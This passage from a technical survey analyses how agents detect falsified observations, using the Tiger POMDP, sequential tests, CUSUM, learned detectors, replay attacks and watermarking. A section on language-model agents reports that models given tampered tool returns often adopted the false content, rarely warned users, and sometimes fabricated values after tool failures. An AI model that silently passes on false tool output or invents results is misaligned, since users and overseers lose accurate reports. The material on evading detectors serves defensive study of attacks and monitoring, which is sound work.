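Khazraei and colleagues find a similar separation in control systems. In their attack, a deceiver shifts the readings slightly, and the physical system's instability amplifies the error. If the deceiver knows the system's state accurately, under certain conditions it can push the system far from its intended state while every detector performs close to random guessing. A controller that returns the system to its normal state more quickly makes this attack harder to detect, because the false readings soon resemble normal ones.

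In the Tiger problem, falsification changes how often the readings agree. The first two readings agree with probability 0.745 when they are honest, 0.5 under the random kernel, and 1 under the always-false kernel, where both readings indicate the wrong door. An agent that looks only for surprising disagreements would miss the always-false kernel, because its readings have unusually high predictive probabilities.

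With only one reading, there is nothing to compare it with. With an even prior, it is "left" half the time under both the honest model and any kernel that treats the two doors alike, which is every kernel in the table except the one that always reports "left".

Except under the random kernel, the agents that Zhang and Zhu trained averaged fewer than 1.5 listens, so most of their games must have ended after one reading and left nothing to test. The agent trained on random readings listened long enough for the falsification to leave a trace in many of its games. An agent that stops after one reading avoids a point or two in listening penalties but cannot detect most kinds of falsification.

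Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, draw a similar contrast for linear control systems such as power grids and water networks. An attacker can easily evade a monitor that checks each moment's measurements separately, but has a much harder time evading one that also checks how measurements at different times fit together.

#### When KL divergence misleads

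In a single game of ten listens, the always-false kernel is easier to detect than the random kernel, even though the table gives it a lower divergence at that length. The best test against the always-false kernel raises the alarm if all ten readings agree. It never misses a deception, but it raises a false alarm in 20% of games with an honest sensor. The best test against the random kernel raises the alarm when at least three readings disagree with the majority. Its false alarm rate is 18%, but it also misses 11% of deceptions.

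The ranking by KL divergence becomes reliable as the record grows. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* builds on the classical Chernoff–Stein lemma. Under this lemma, if a detector must keep its miss rate below a fixed level, its false-alarm rate can fall exponentially as data accumulate, at a rate equal to the KL divergence per step. In a very long game, this divergence is about 0.34 nats per listen for the random kernel and 0.16 for the always-false kernel (derived), so the random kernel eventually becomes easier to detect.

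Researchers who design stealthy attacks rely on this long-run link. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) treats minimising the divergence as equivalent to minimising the probability of detection in the long run. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) also measures stealth by the divergence, partly because the inequalities hold for records of any length. But it cautions that the divergence may be the wrong measure when the record is short. The two ten-listen tests are an example.

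A deceiver who keeps the divergence per step low can still be detected eventually, because the total divergence can grow without limit. Khazraei and colleagues therefore object to definitions of stealth that limit only the divergence per step. They limit the total instead, so that the attack stays hard to detect however long it lasts.

### How an uneven prior exposes inversion

The proof that the inverting kernel is undetectable needs an even prior. Suppose instead that the tiger is behind the left door in 70% of games, and the agent knows this. An honest first reading is "left" with probability 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64. Under the inverting kernel, the probability is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.36. The divergence is

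$$0.36 \ln\frac{0.36}{0.64} + 0.64 \ln\frac{0.64}{0.36} \approx 0.16 \text{ nats}$$

so even an agent that listens only once per game can expect evidence of 20 to 1 after about nineteen games. If it keeps to the lead-of-two rule, it collects 0.30 nats per game and needs about ten (derived).

Listening longer in the same game helps little. After hundreds of readings, the agent will know whether most are "left" or "right". But most readings are "right" in 30% of games with an unaltered sensor and in 70% of games with an inverted one. The best test on one game, however long, therefore has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of 30% each, and the divergence levels off at 0.34 nats.

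Kiefer and Sistla explain that an observer who can restart the process to collect many separate sequences will eventually detect any difference between two models. With only one sequence, however long, the observer may be unable to tell two different models apart with confidence. Doing so requires a total variation distance of 1 between the models' distributions over infinite sequences, and for the inverted Tiger game the distance is only 0.4. The agent therefore needs new games, with the tiger placed afresh, more than it needs additional readings from the same game.

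Knowing more about the starting state makes the trace stronger. If the agent were certain that the tiger was on the left, inversion would change the probability of a "left" reading from 0.85 to 0.15. Each listen would then provide 1.21 nats of evidence, which would keep accumulating within a single game. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) studies the same effect in control systems. If the detector knows the initial state completely, an attack can be undetectable only if it doesn't change the sensor output at all.

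### A wrong model or a deceiver

A trace is evidence that the honest model is wrong. Someone may be falsifying the readings, but the sensor may also have worn out, or the designer may have estimated a probability badly. Pasqualetti and colleagues model component failures and attacks with the same unknown input, and they distinguish detecting that something is wrong from identifying which parts of the system are responsible.

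Ordinary faults can leave clearer traces than serious deception. Suppose the microphone has deteriorated and is now correct 80% of the time instead of 85%. This lowers the lead-of-two agent's reward by only 1.1 points per game, but after about 190 games the agent has evidence of 20 to 1 against the honest model (derived). Under the inverting kernel, the agent loses 28.2 points per game, and with an even prior it could play forever without finding any evidence of the falsification. No model of a real sensor is exact, so an agent that treats every departure from its model as an attack will eventually mistake even a small error in the model for one.

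The example with the uneven prior has the same weakness. An inverted sensor in a game where the tiger is on the left 70% of the time produces the same histories as a normal sensor in a game where the tiger is on the right 70% of the time. The agent can treat the excess of "right" readings as evidence of inversion only if it trusts its prior more than its sensor, and it has no reason to do so if it learned the prior from earlier readings by the same sensor.

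With an even prior and any kernel that treats the doors alike, the exchange of terms that hides inversion also makes sensors with truth rates of $q$ and $1-q$ produce identical histories. The agent can learn from listening that the sensor's truth rate is either 0.6 or 0.4, but not which.

The always-false kernel is the extreme case, because its truth rate is 0 and its counterpart is a perfect sensor. If an agent's readings always agree within each game, it can be sure that its honest model is wrong, but it can't tell whether someone is falsifying every reading or has given it a better microphone. The lead-of-two agent's usual choice of door earns 8 points per game if the microphone is perfect and loses 22 if every reading is false.

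## Testing the observation stream for falsification

An agent with enough histories can detect any kernel that changes their distribution. How many it needs depends on what it knows. An agent that suspects a particular kernel can test for it directly, while one with only its honest model must look for any departure from that model. An agent without an explicit model has to learn what normal readings look like. All the tests in this section are passive, meaning that the agent acts as it normally would and only examines the readings it receives.

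### A known kernel

An agent that suspects a particular kernel can run two belief updates on the same readings. The first uses the honest sensor probabilities $O(o|s',a)$. The second uses the probabilities that the kernel would produce,

$$O_K(o'|s',a) = \sum_{o} K(o'|o)\,O(o|s',a)$$

where $K(o'|o)$ is the probability that the kernel turns reading $o$ into $o'$. Each update gives its own predictive probability for the reading that arrives. The agent adds up the logarithms of their ratios:

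$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = \ln\frac{Q(o_i\,|\,h_{i-1})}{P(o_i\,|\,h_{i-1})}$$

Here $h_{i-1}$ is the history before reading $i$, $Q$ is the prediction with the kernel, and $P$ is the prediction without it. The tally $S_n$ rises when the readings fit the kernel better and falls when they fit the honest model better.

The agent can apply Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to this tally to decide whether the readings are falsified. It chooses a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$. It raises the alarm when the tally reaches $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$, accepts the readings as genuine when the tally falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$, and otherwise waits for more readings. With both rates at 5%, the thresholds are $\pm\ln 19$, or about $\pm 2.94$ nats.

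The random kernel in the Tiger problem is an example (all the Tiger figures in this section are derived). The lead-of-two agent's readings again fall into pairs, and only the second reading of each pair carries evidence. It agrees with the first with probability 0.745 under the honest model and 0.5 under the kernel, so a disagreement adds ln(0.5/0.255) = 0.67 to the tally and an agreement subtracts 0.40. Under the random kernel, a game has on average one disagreeing pair before the agreeing pair that ends it, for an average gain of 0.27 nats per game.

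Dividing 2.94 by 0.27 gives 10.7 games. Wald's formula accounts for runs that end in the wrong verdict and gives 9.7 games, but it assumes that the tally stops exactly on a threshold. The last disagreement usually carries the tally about 0.3 nats past the threshold, which raises the average to about eleven games. Over those games, the agent receives about 43 readings and scores about 170 points less than it would with unfalsified readings.

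A test that can stop early saves a lot of time. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a bound under which any fixed-length test with 5% error rates needs a divergence of at least 2.65 nats. The bound applies in both directions, and an honest sensor provides only 0.17 nats of evidence per game against the random kernel. A fixed-length test therefore needs at least 16 games, and the best one needs about 28.

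The agent can also decide within one game whether the readings are falsified, if it keeps listening. Under the honest model, a long run of readings should mostly favor one side, so each contrary reading becomes stronger evidence of falsification as they accumulate. The expected evidence reaches 2.95 nats after fifteen listens, which is an average, like the figure of eleven games. A test that always stopped at fifteen listens would raise a false alarm in 6% of games and miss 12% of deceptions. Bringing both rates below 5% would take 23 listens.

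Wald's formula applies to separate Tiger games because they are independent, but not always to readings within one game, which all depend on where the tiger is. Darwin and Kiefer (2022), in *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models*, show that the average evidence per reading settles to a limit in hidden Markov models, but the limit can differ from run to run. If the limit can be zero, the expected length of the test can be infinite.

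The inverting kernel with an uneven prior is a case of this kind, so the agent needs new games to detect it. If the tiger is on the left in 70% of games, no sequence of readings from a single game can be more than 7/3 times as likely under one model as under the other. The tally for one game therefore stays within 0.85 of zero and never reaches either threshold.

A test that is certain to finish may still be slow. Darwin and Kiefer apply the test to two models of sleep, one for healthy people and one for people with a disease, based on electrical recordings divided into 30-second intervals. Evidence builds up at about 0.008 nats per interval, so reaching a verdict with 5% error rates would take about three hours of sleep.

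### An unknown starting time

Wald's test assumes that the readings are either all honest or all falsified. But a deceiver may start falsifying only after the first hundred games. By then the test would usually have stopped, having accepted the readings as honest after about 16 games. If the agent had kept adding to the same tally, the tally would be about −17 after a hundred games, and the random kernel would then need about 60 games just to bring it back to zero.

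In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced a simple remedy, the cumulative sum or CUSUM procedure. The agent never lets the tally fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell_n), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The test raises the alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. Suppose the readings in one Tiger game are left, right, right, left, left, left. The first two pairs disagree and the third agrees, so $W_n$ rises to 0.67 and 1.35, then falls to 0.95. If each of the next three games ends after two agreeing readings, $W_n$ falls to 0.55, 0.15 and 0. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this recursion is equivalent to computing the evidence for every possible starting time and keeping the largest value.

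CUSUM runs until it raises an alarm, so even on honest observations it will eventually raise a false one, however high the threshold. The defender can make false alarms rarer by raising the threshold, but detection then takes longer. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a series of normally distributed readings whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 samples. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 samples after it occurs. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it produces a false alarm at sample 112.

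For rare false alarms, the trade has a simple form. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ per observation, the agent sets $b = |\ln \alpha|$, and the average delay is then roughly

$$\frac{|\ln \alpha|}{D(Q\|P)}$$

Treating each Tiger game as one observation, with a divergence of 0.27 nats under the random kernel, gives the following delays.

| Average time between false alarms | Threshold (nats) | Approximate detection delay |
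|---|---|---|
| 100 games | 4.6 | 17 games |
| 1,000 games | 6.9 | 25 games |
| 10,000 games | 9.2 | 34 games |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about eight games to the delay, during which the agent loses about 130 more points under the random kernel. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the agent does after an alarm. If an alarm only triggers an easy check of the microphone, the lowest threshold may be best.

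A CUSUM designed for one kernel can miss another completely. The always-false kernel makes every pair agree, and each agreement lowers the tally for the random kernel, so $W$ stays at zero. In a tally designed for the always-false kernel, each agreement adds 0.29, and a single disagreement resets the tally to zero because that kernel cannot produce a disagreement.

An agent that suspects several kernels can run a CUSUM for each and raise the alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. This is a case of what Xie and colleagues call the generalised likelihood ratio approach, which uses the best-fitting alternative. They also describe a version that averages over the alternatives. The best-fit version is easy to update with a short list of kernels, but with a continuous range the agent generally has to reprocess old readings at every step. Each additional kernel also increases the chance of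 a false alarm when the readings are genuine.

### An unknown kernel

An agent with no list of suspects still has the predictive probabilities from its own belief updates. The surprise of a reading is the negative logarithm of its predictive probability. The honest model also determines how surprising the next reading should be on average, so the agent can keep a running total of the difference:

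$$Z_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\ln P(o_i\,|\,h_{i-1}) - H_i\Big], \qquad H_i = -\sum_{o} P(o\,|\,h_{i-1})\ln P(o\,|\,h_{i-1})$$

If the honest model is correct, $Z_n$ averages zero whatever actions the agent takes. A large positive total means the readings are harder to predict than they should be, and a large negative total means they are too easy to predict.

The subtraction matters because a low predictive probability is not suspicious in itself. If a sensor has a thousand equally likely readings, each has a probability of 0.001, and one of them must occur. In the Tiger problem, no reading can have a predictive probability below 0.15, because an honest microphone is wrong that often even when the agent is certain of the tiger's position. A coin toss produces such a reading with probability 0.5, so one surprising reading can favour the random kernel by at most 3.3 to 1. A monitor that judged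 each reading separately, like the Shewhart charts used in industrial quality control, would raise an alarm either at every disagreement or never. Xie and colleagues call this weakness "information loss".

The agent also has to condition each prediction on the whole history. A monitor that treated Tiger readings as independent coin tosses would accept the random kernel and flag the honest microphone, because ten identical readings in a row have a probability of only 0.002 under that assumption. The probability is actually 0.20 when an honest microphone picks up the same tiger ten times.

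For the lead-of-two agent, each disagreement adds 0.80 to $Z_n$ and each agreement subtracts 0.27, so the total depends only on how many pairs disagree. An honest sensor should produce about 13 disagreements in 50 pairs. Suppose the agent raises the alarm if it counts at least 19 disagreements or at most 5.

| Source of the readings | Expected disagreements in 50 pairs | Games needed for 50 pairs | Chance of an alarm |
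|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sensor | 13 | 37 | 4% |
| Worn microphone (80% accurate) | 16 | 34 | 22% |
| Noise-adding kernel | 24 | 26 | 94% |
| Random kernel | 25 | 25 | 97% |
| Inverting kernel | 13 | 37 | 4% |
| Always-false kernel | 0 | 50 | 100% |

In the Tiger problem, not knowing the kernel lengthens the test less than one might expect. An agent that knew to look for the random kernel, and so watched only for too many disagreements, would still need about 44 pairs in a fixed-length test. This is partly because the problem has so few possible readings that the total surprise and the likelihood ratio for the random kernel both reduce to the same count. With a richer sensor, however, a kernel can change the readings in many ways without changing their average surprise.

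Even in the Tiger problem, falsified readings can have an average excess surprise of zero. This happens if a deceiver makes the first reading of every game "left" and then keeps the usual rate of agreement. Anyone who counted the first readings would notice the pattern within a few games. Typicality and compression tests can detect some patterns of this kind.

### Particles that stop matching the readings

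An exact belief update is rarely feasible in large problems. POMCP, the planner that Zhang and Zhu used for their rover, instead filters a collection of possible states, or particles, against each reading. The share of particles that survives estimates the reading's predictive probability. For example, if 850 of 1,000 particles have the tiger on the left and a reading of "right" arrives, about 255 particles will survive, which matches the exact probability of 0.255 closely. Such a planner can therefore monitor surprise by recording its survival rates.

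Particles can run out even when no observation has been falsified. Ten readings that each had a probability of one half will reduce 1,000 particles to about one, unless the planner adds new ones. The agent can also infer little from an empty collection about how unlikely the reading was. With 1,000 particles, a reading with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually leave no survivors, just as an impossible one would. To use depletion as evidence of falsification, the agent has to record the survival rate at each step before refilling the collection, and compare it with the expected rate.

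The rover's rock sensor can give much stronger evidence of falsification than the tiger's microphone. In Zhang and Zhu's version of the game, a reading taken at distance $d$ from a rock is correct with probability $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 2^{-d/20})$, which equals 1 at the rock. If the rover checks a rock while standing on it and the reading is "good", every surviving particle has a good rock at that position. If a second check from the same spot gives "bad", no particle can match it. An honest sensor never produces this result, but under the random kernel two such checks disagree half the time. One contradiction therefore proves the honest model wrong, provided the real sensor is also perfect at zero distance.

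These tests require the planner to simulate readings from the honest model. If the simulator includes the falsification kernel, as Zhang and Zhu's may have in at least one experiment, the particles will match the falsified readings, leaving no evidence of falsification.

### Learned detectors

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning have no explicit model of their sensors. Researchers have built detectors for these agents by training a separate network to predict what normally happens next. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) introduced benchmarks based on common reinforcement-learning tasks and a recurrent network that monitors its own prediction errors. "Out-of-distribution" data are data that differ from the training data.

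The detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) uses five networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution for the next state from the current state and action. It draws 200 samples from each distribution and flags an anomaly when the observed next state is far from the closest of the 1,000 samples. Monitoring the predicted probability of the observed state is a similar method, but Haider and colleagues found that the distance to samples worked at least as well, and clearly better on tasks with many state variables.

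They tested the detector on Danesh and Fern's sensor faults in seven simulated control tasks. Each fault began at a random moment and lasted until the end of the episode. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector scores a faulty step higher than a normal one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Sensor fault | AUC across the seven tasks |
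|---|---|
| Random noise added | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sensor shut down | 0.87–1.00 |
| Calibration failure | 0.89–1.00 |
| Gradual drift | 0.57–1.00 |

Drift was hardest to detect in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where it lowered the agent's reward by only 6%. Haider and colleagues consider it acceptable to miss disturbances that do little harm. The inverting kernel shows that more harmful faults are not always easier to detect, though none of these faults was designed to deceive.

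A working detector needs a single threshold, whereas AUC summarises performance across all of them. Haider and colleagues tried setting the threshold from normal data alone, using either the mean or the highest score in a few undisturbed episodes, but neither was reliable. In tests with severe physical disturbances, the highest score worked much better for the pole-balancing task, and the mean worked much better for a running robot, whose episodes were longer. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long episode. At 1% per step, an honest episode of 1,000 steps produces about ten false alarms. A CUSUM over the scores would help because it raises an alarm only after anomalies accumulate.

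More recent detectors are more varied and need less computation. *DEEDEE* (2025) reduces the data to two statistics, an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues report that it is about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong earlier detectors, with roughly one six-hundredth of the computation. They take this as a sign that many kinds of anomaly show up in simple statistics. In the Tiger problem, however, the average share of "left" readings is one half under both the honest sensor and the random kernel. Only the second statistic could separate them, and only if it preserved the dependence between readings within a game.

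*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead fits two models and compares the support they give to a transition and to its reverse. The tests cover corrupted observations, faulty actions and changed dynamics. The paper also identifies a general source of false detections with learned models. Their errors tend to grow late in an episode, or when a robot touches something, so a detector may respond to this trend even when the anomaly has had no effect. The paper's method cancels the trend before attributing a detection to the anomaly.

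Unlike the Tiger table, none of these figures gives both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate at a stated threshold, and an improvement in accuracy or AUC can leave both rates unknown. The results also leave a gap for POMDP agents, because Haider and colleagues tested only tasks in which the agent normally sees the full state. When the state is hidden, a detector needs some memory of the history to predict the next reading properly.

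### Language-model agents with tampered tools

An agent built on a large language model gets much of its information from tools such as web search, so changing what a tool returns falsifies an observation. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models respond when only the part of a real tool return that bears on the answer is changed. The search tool gave an outdated answer or one easily confused with the correct answer, a second language model's summary of a document contained a false main claim, and a code executor returned numbers that were wrong by up to a factor of two, with the sign reversed half the time.

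The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent used the false content in its final answer. The override rate is the same share, computed only over questions the model could answer correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adoption varied widely by model. With the code executor, it ranged from 5% for Muse Glimmer to 60% for GPT-5.4 nano. In a smaller version of the search test, four larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted the false answer about half the time. Agents adopted absurd returns less often. When the search results gave an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents repeated it in 12.6% of cases.

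An agent can show signs of suspicion and still adopt a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues found that nearly every model called the code executor more often when its returns were corrupted. In runs where two Qwen models adopted a false number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and contained the correct value in well over half. But when models adopted false content in the search and code tests, only 4.2% of their final answers included a warning to the user, and one model gave most of those warnings. Excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%.

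Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three models, recorded just after the first return from the code executor. The classifiers separated corrupted from correct returns almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.993, so the activations evidently contain a usable trace of the corruption. But the training examples had the same kind of corruption as the test examples, so this result is comparable to a test for a known kernel and doesn't show how well the classifiers would detect a new kind of corruption.

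Prompting six of the models to check conflicting returns with further tool calls helped a little. Adoption fell from 40% to 30% for the code executor and from 75% to 70% for search. The prompt hardly changed accuracy when the returns were correct. The gain may have been smaller for search because Yang and colleagues fixed one false answer for each question, so every further search could return it again. Repeated results from one corrupted source agree with each other, as readings do under the always-false kernel.

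Other studies also suggest that unreported problems are hard to notice. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), where tools failed without tampering, agents asserted a value they had not received, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response reported the failure. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), one wrong but validly formatted argument in a tool call raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points, and by 44.7 when the call ran without an error message. A lightweight monitor running alongside the agent returned no verdict in most cases.

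A second language model can do better as a monitor. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that a monitor model that based its checks on the tools' structured outputs reduced fabrication and increased correct recoveries. But if a deceiver controlled those outputs, the monitor would read the same falsified data as the agent.

These agents resemble a POMDP planner in that they act on incomplete information, and an answer given without tools is something like a prior belief. A planner might also accept the false returns. Suppose a model is right 93% of the time on its own, and its assumed error rate for a code executor is one in a thousand runs. If the two disagree, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 75 to 1 that the executor is right. Many of the overrides in Yang and colleagues' code tests could therefore be reasonable conclusions from a mistaken estimate of the tool's reliability.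 That would not justify accepting "11" as the name of a chancellor.

The larger difference is that a planner could add up evidence from one task to the next and raise an alarm at a threshold chosen in advance. It would give the executor's contradictory answer a predictive probability of about 0.07, and three in a row would bring the product down to about 0.0003. The language-model agents had no explicit sensor model, running tally or alarm rule, and Yang and colleagues gave them separate tasks with no record of earlier conflicts. Their study measures whether an agent notices and reports a falsified return immediately, which is harder than what any of the sequential tests requires of a Tiger agent.

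## Acting to expose falsification

With an even prior, listening alone cannot expose the inverting kernel, because inverted readings have exactly the same statistics as unaltered ones. To detect such a kernel, an agent has to create a situation in which the two would differ. It can take a reading when it already knows the answer, compare the reading with a source the deceiver cannot alter, or secretly disturb the world and check whether the readings show the disturbance. Its rewards may also expose the falsification without a deliberate test.

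### Checking a known state

In the Tiger problem, an agent can test its microphone by listening when the tiger is in plain view. An honest microphone then reports the correct door with probability 0.85 and an inverted one with probability 0.15, so two or three listens provide, on average, 20-to-1 evidence between them. (All the Tiger figures in this section are derived.) The test also separates the always-false kernel from a perfect microphone, which listening alone cannot do. Each false reading about a visible tiger provides 1.90 nats of evidence, compared with about 0.16 per listen in a long ordinary game. For the random kernel, the test provides only 0.34 nats per listen, about the same as in a long ordinary game, but it does so from the first listen.

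Sometimes an agent can reach a known state by its own actions. The robot in the four-cell corridor moves as intended with probability 0.9, so if it keeps moving east, it will end up at the east wall most of the time, whatever its sensor reports. From there, each further attempt has a one in ten chance of moving it back to the adjacent goal cell. If reaching the goal doesn't end the run, the probability of 29 attempts without sighting the goal is below 5%, so that outcome gives the robot good reason to doubt its sensor. This works only if the robot trusts its model of its own movements more than its sensor.

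A check of this kind tests only the readings that occur in the known state. The deceiver that Rahmani and colleagues modelled does not falsify the reading at the robot's starting position, so a robot that returned there to check its sensor would find nothing wrong. A deceiver who recognises a check can also stop falsifying until it is over, so the agent should make its checks hard to predict.

### Comparing a second channel

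Suppose the agent has a second microphone, also correct 85% of the time, whose errors are independent of the first's. The first readings from two honest microphones agree with probability 0.745. If a deceiver inverts one of the microphones, the probability falls to 0.255, regardless of the prior. One comparison provides 0.53 nats, so about six games with one comparison each give evidence of 20 to 1. Further comparisons in the same game provide more, up to 1.21 nats each, as the two microphones' accumulated readings point more strongly to opposite doors.

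Against the random kernel, a second microphone is no better than a second listen. Either way, the probability of a disagreement rises from 0.255 to 0.5, which provides 0.14 nats of evidence.

The comparison shows that one microphone is wrong but, with an even prior, not which one. The agent needs a third microphone to outvote the faulty one, or some other reason to trust one of the two. It also needs to know that the deceiver can't tamper with both. If the deceiver inverts both microphones, perhaps because they share a cable, they again agree with probability 0.745 and the comparison no longer reveals the falsification.

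In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption about a robot arm. Their attacker can replace the camera images but not the measurements of the arm's position and speed. They use these measurements to bring the arm to a safe stop after an alarm, but use a different method to raise the alarm.

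### Rewards as evidence

The belief update uses only actions and observations. But many agents also receive rewards as they act, and a reward depends on the true state. In the Tiger problem, a reward of −20 reveals the tiger's position with certainty.

Suppose the agent hears two agreeing readings, opens the other door and meets the tiger. Both readings were then wrong. The ratio of the probabilities of this outcome under inversion and under the honest model is

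$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.15^2} = \frac{0.7225}{0.0225} \approx 32.1$$

An agent that initially gave inversion a probability of 1% should raise it to 24% after one loss and 91% after a second. Each loss multiplies the odds of inversion by 32.1 and each safe door divides them by the same factor, so the total update depends only on the number of losses minus the number of safe doors. Some caution after a single loss is reasonable, because an agent with an honest microphone still opens the tiger's door in about one game in 33.

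A loss is weaker evidence of inversion when the agent listens less before opening a door. Zhang and Zhu's agent, trained on honest readings, usually opened a door after one reading. A loss after a single reading favours inversion by only 5.7 to 1, which raises its probability from 1% to 5%. That agent would need four losses to reach 91%, while the lead-of-two agent needs two.

The table gives the evidence, in nats, that the lead-of-two agent can expect from one game under each kernel.

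| Kernel | From the readings | From the door | Together | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-adding | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 9.5 |
| Always "left" | 0.99 | 1.07 | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| Random | 0.27 | 1.07 | 1.3 | 15.4 |
| Inverting | 0 | 3.26 | 3.3 | 28.2 |
| Always-false | 0.29 | 3.50 | 3.8 | 28.4 |

Unlike the evidence from the readings, the evidence from the door never falls as the harm increases, because nearly all the lost reward comes from opening the wrong door, and that event also reveals the kernel. Inversion therefore becomes one of the easiest kernels to detect. An agent that raised the alarm whenever it met the tiger would have false-alarm and miss rates of 3% each after one game.

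All of this depends on the agent seeing its rewards promptly. If it learned only its total score after every ten games, it could still work out how often it had met the tiger, since it knows how often it listened, but by then inversion would have reduced its score by about 282 points.

Rewards can also be too sparse to expose falsification. A rover that skips a rock receives no reward, so it never finds out whether the rock was good. Under the always-false kernel, Zhang and Zhu's rover sampled no rocks. Its only reward was for reaching the exit, which provided no evidence about its rock sensor.

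A deceiver who can falsify rewards as well as observations can remove the evidence entirely, for example by reporting +10 when the agent meets the tiger. Zhang and Zhu cite work by Huang and Zhu on falsified cost signals in reinforcement learning. In one of their own experiments, Zhang and Zhu attached a small bonus to falsified readings. This would have added evidence, because a rover that monitored its rewards could have taken the unexplained bonus as a sign of interference.

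Many agents never see a reward at run time. Their designers use a reward function for planning or training, but nobody measures the result once the agent is working. The agent can still calculate its expected reward, which is 9.1 points for opening a door after two agreeing readings. But it calculates that number from its belief, so the number is the same whether the microphone's readings are accurate or inverted.

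### Watermarking

In a replay attack, the deceiver records true readings and plays them back later. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Stuxnet, in which attackers raised centrifuge pressure beyond the safe limit at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and replaced the true readings with recorded ones.

A Tiger agent would be just as helpless if, in every game, the deceiver played it a new recording from someone else's game. The recorded readings have the same statistics as genuine ones, so a passive test cannot detect them, but they are unrelated to where the tiger is now. The lead-of-two agent then opens the tiger's door half the time and averages −7.7 points.

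The agent can expose a replayed recording if it has a lever that moves the tiger to the other side. Before each reading after the first, it secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to pull the lever. If the readings are genuine, the second fits the agent's choice 74.5% of the time, meaning it indicates the other door after a pull and the same door otherwise. A recording made before the coin tosses can't depend on them. Once the agent corrects for its own pulls, the replayed readings therefore look exactly like those of the random kernel, and the sequential test for that kernel exposes them in about eleven games.

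The lever can't expose inversion, because an inverted reading also changes sides when the tiger does. A lever that let the agent choose the tiger's side would work, since the agent would then know where the tiger is.

#### The mechanism and the statistic

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli brought this idea into control engineering in 2009, and it is now called physical watermarking. At each step $k$ the controller works out its best command $u_k^*$ and adds a random signal $e_k$ that it keeps secret:

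$$u_k = u_k^* + e_k, \qquad e_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_e)$$

It then predicts the next sensor reading from the command it actually sent. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual, $\gamma_k$. The detector computes

$$g_k = \gamma_k^{T}\, \Sigma_0^{-1} \gamma_k$$

where $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of honest residuals, and raises the alarm when $g_k$ is too large. This is a $\chi^2$ test. With honest readings, $g_k$ averages the number of sensor measurements.

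Without the watermark, this test often fails to detect replay. According to *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021), the test is useless whenever the matrix that describes how the controller's predictions respond to the readings is stable. The predictions then come to match the recording. The watermark prevents this because each prediction includes the effect of a random signal that the recording doesn't contain.

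A simple machine shows the size of the effect (the figures are derived). After the controller subtracts the effect of $u_k^*$, the machine's reading is the latest watermark, with variance 0.5, plus noise with variance 1. When the readings are genuine, the residual is only the noise. Under replay, the residual also includes the old watermark from the recording minus the new one, so its variance doubles to 2. The $\chi^2$ test uses only the size of the residual, which provides 0.15 nats per step, or evidence of 20 to 1 in about 20 steps.

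The controller can detect falsification faster by checking whether the residual is related to the watermark it has just sent. This test takes only ten steps. Its advantage is much greater for a weak watermark. With a watermark variance of 0.05, it takes about 120 steps, while a test of the residual's size alone takes about 1,280. Naha and colleagues use the joint statistics of the residual and the watermark for this reason, and *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) applies a CUSUM test to them.

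In the same machine, the equivalent of the inverting kernel is a deceiver reversing the sign of every reading. Without a watermark, the reversal leaves no trace because the noise looks the same as before. A watermark of variance 0.5 pushes in a known direction, unlike the swapping lever, and the joint comparison then provides 1 nat per step.

#### The control cost

The watermark makes the machine perform slightly worse at every step. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, therefore treat detection as a trade-off against performance. Engineers usually measure the performance loss by the increase in LQG (linear quadratic Gaussian) cost, which adds up squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. This increase is proportional to the variance of the watermark.

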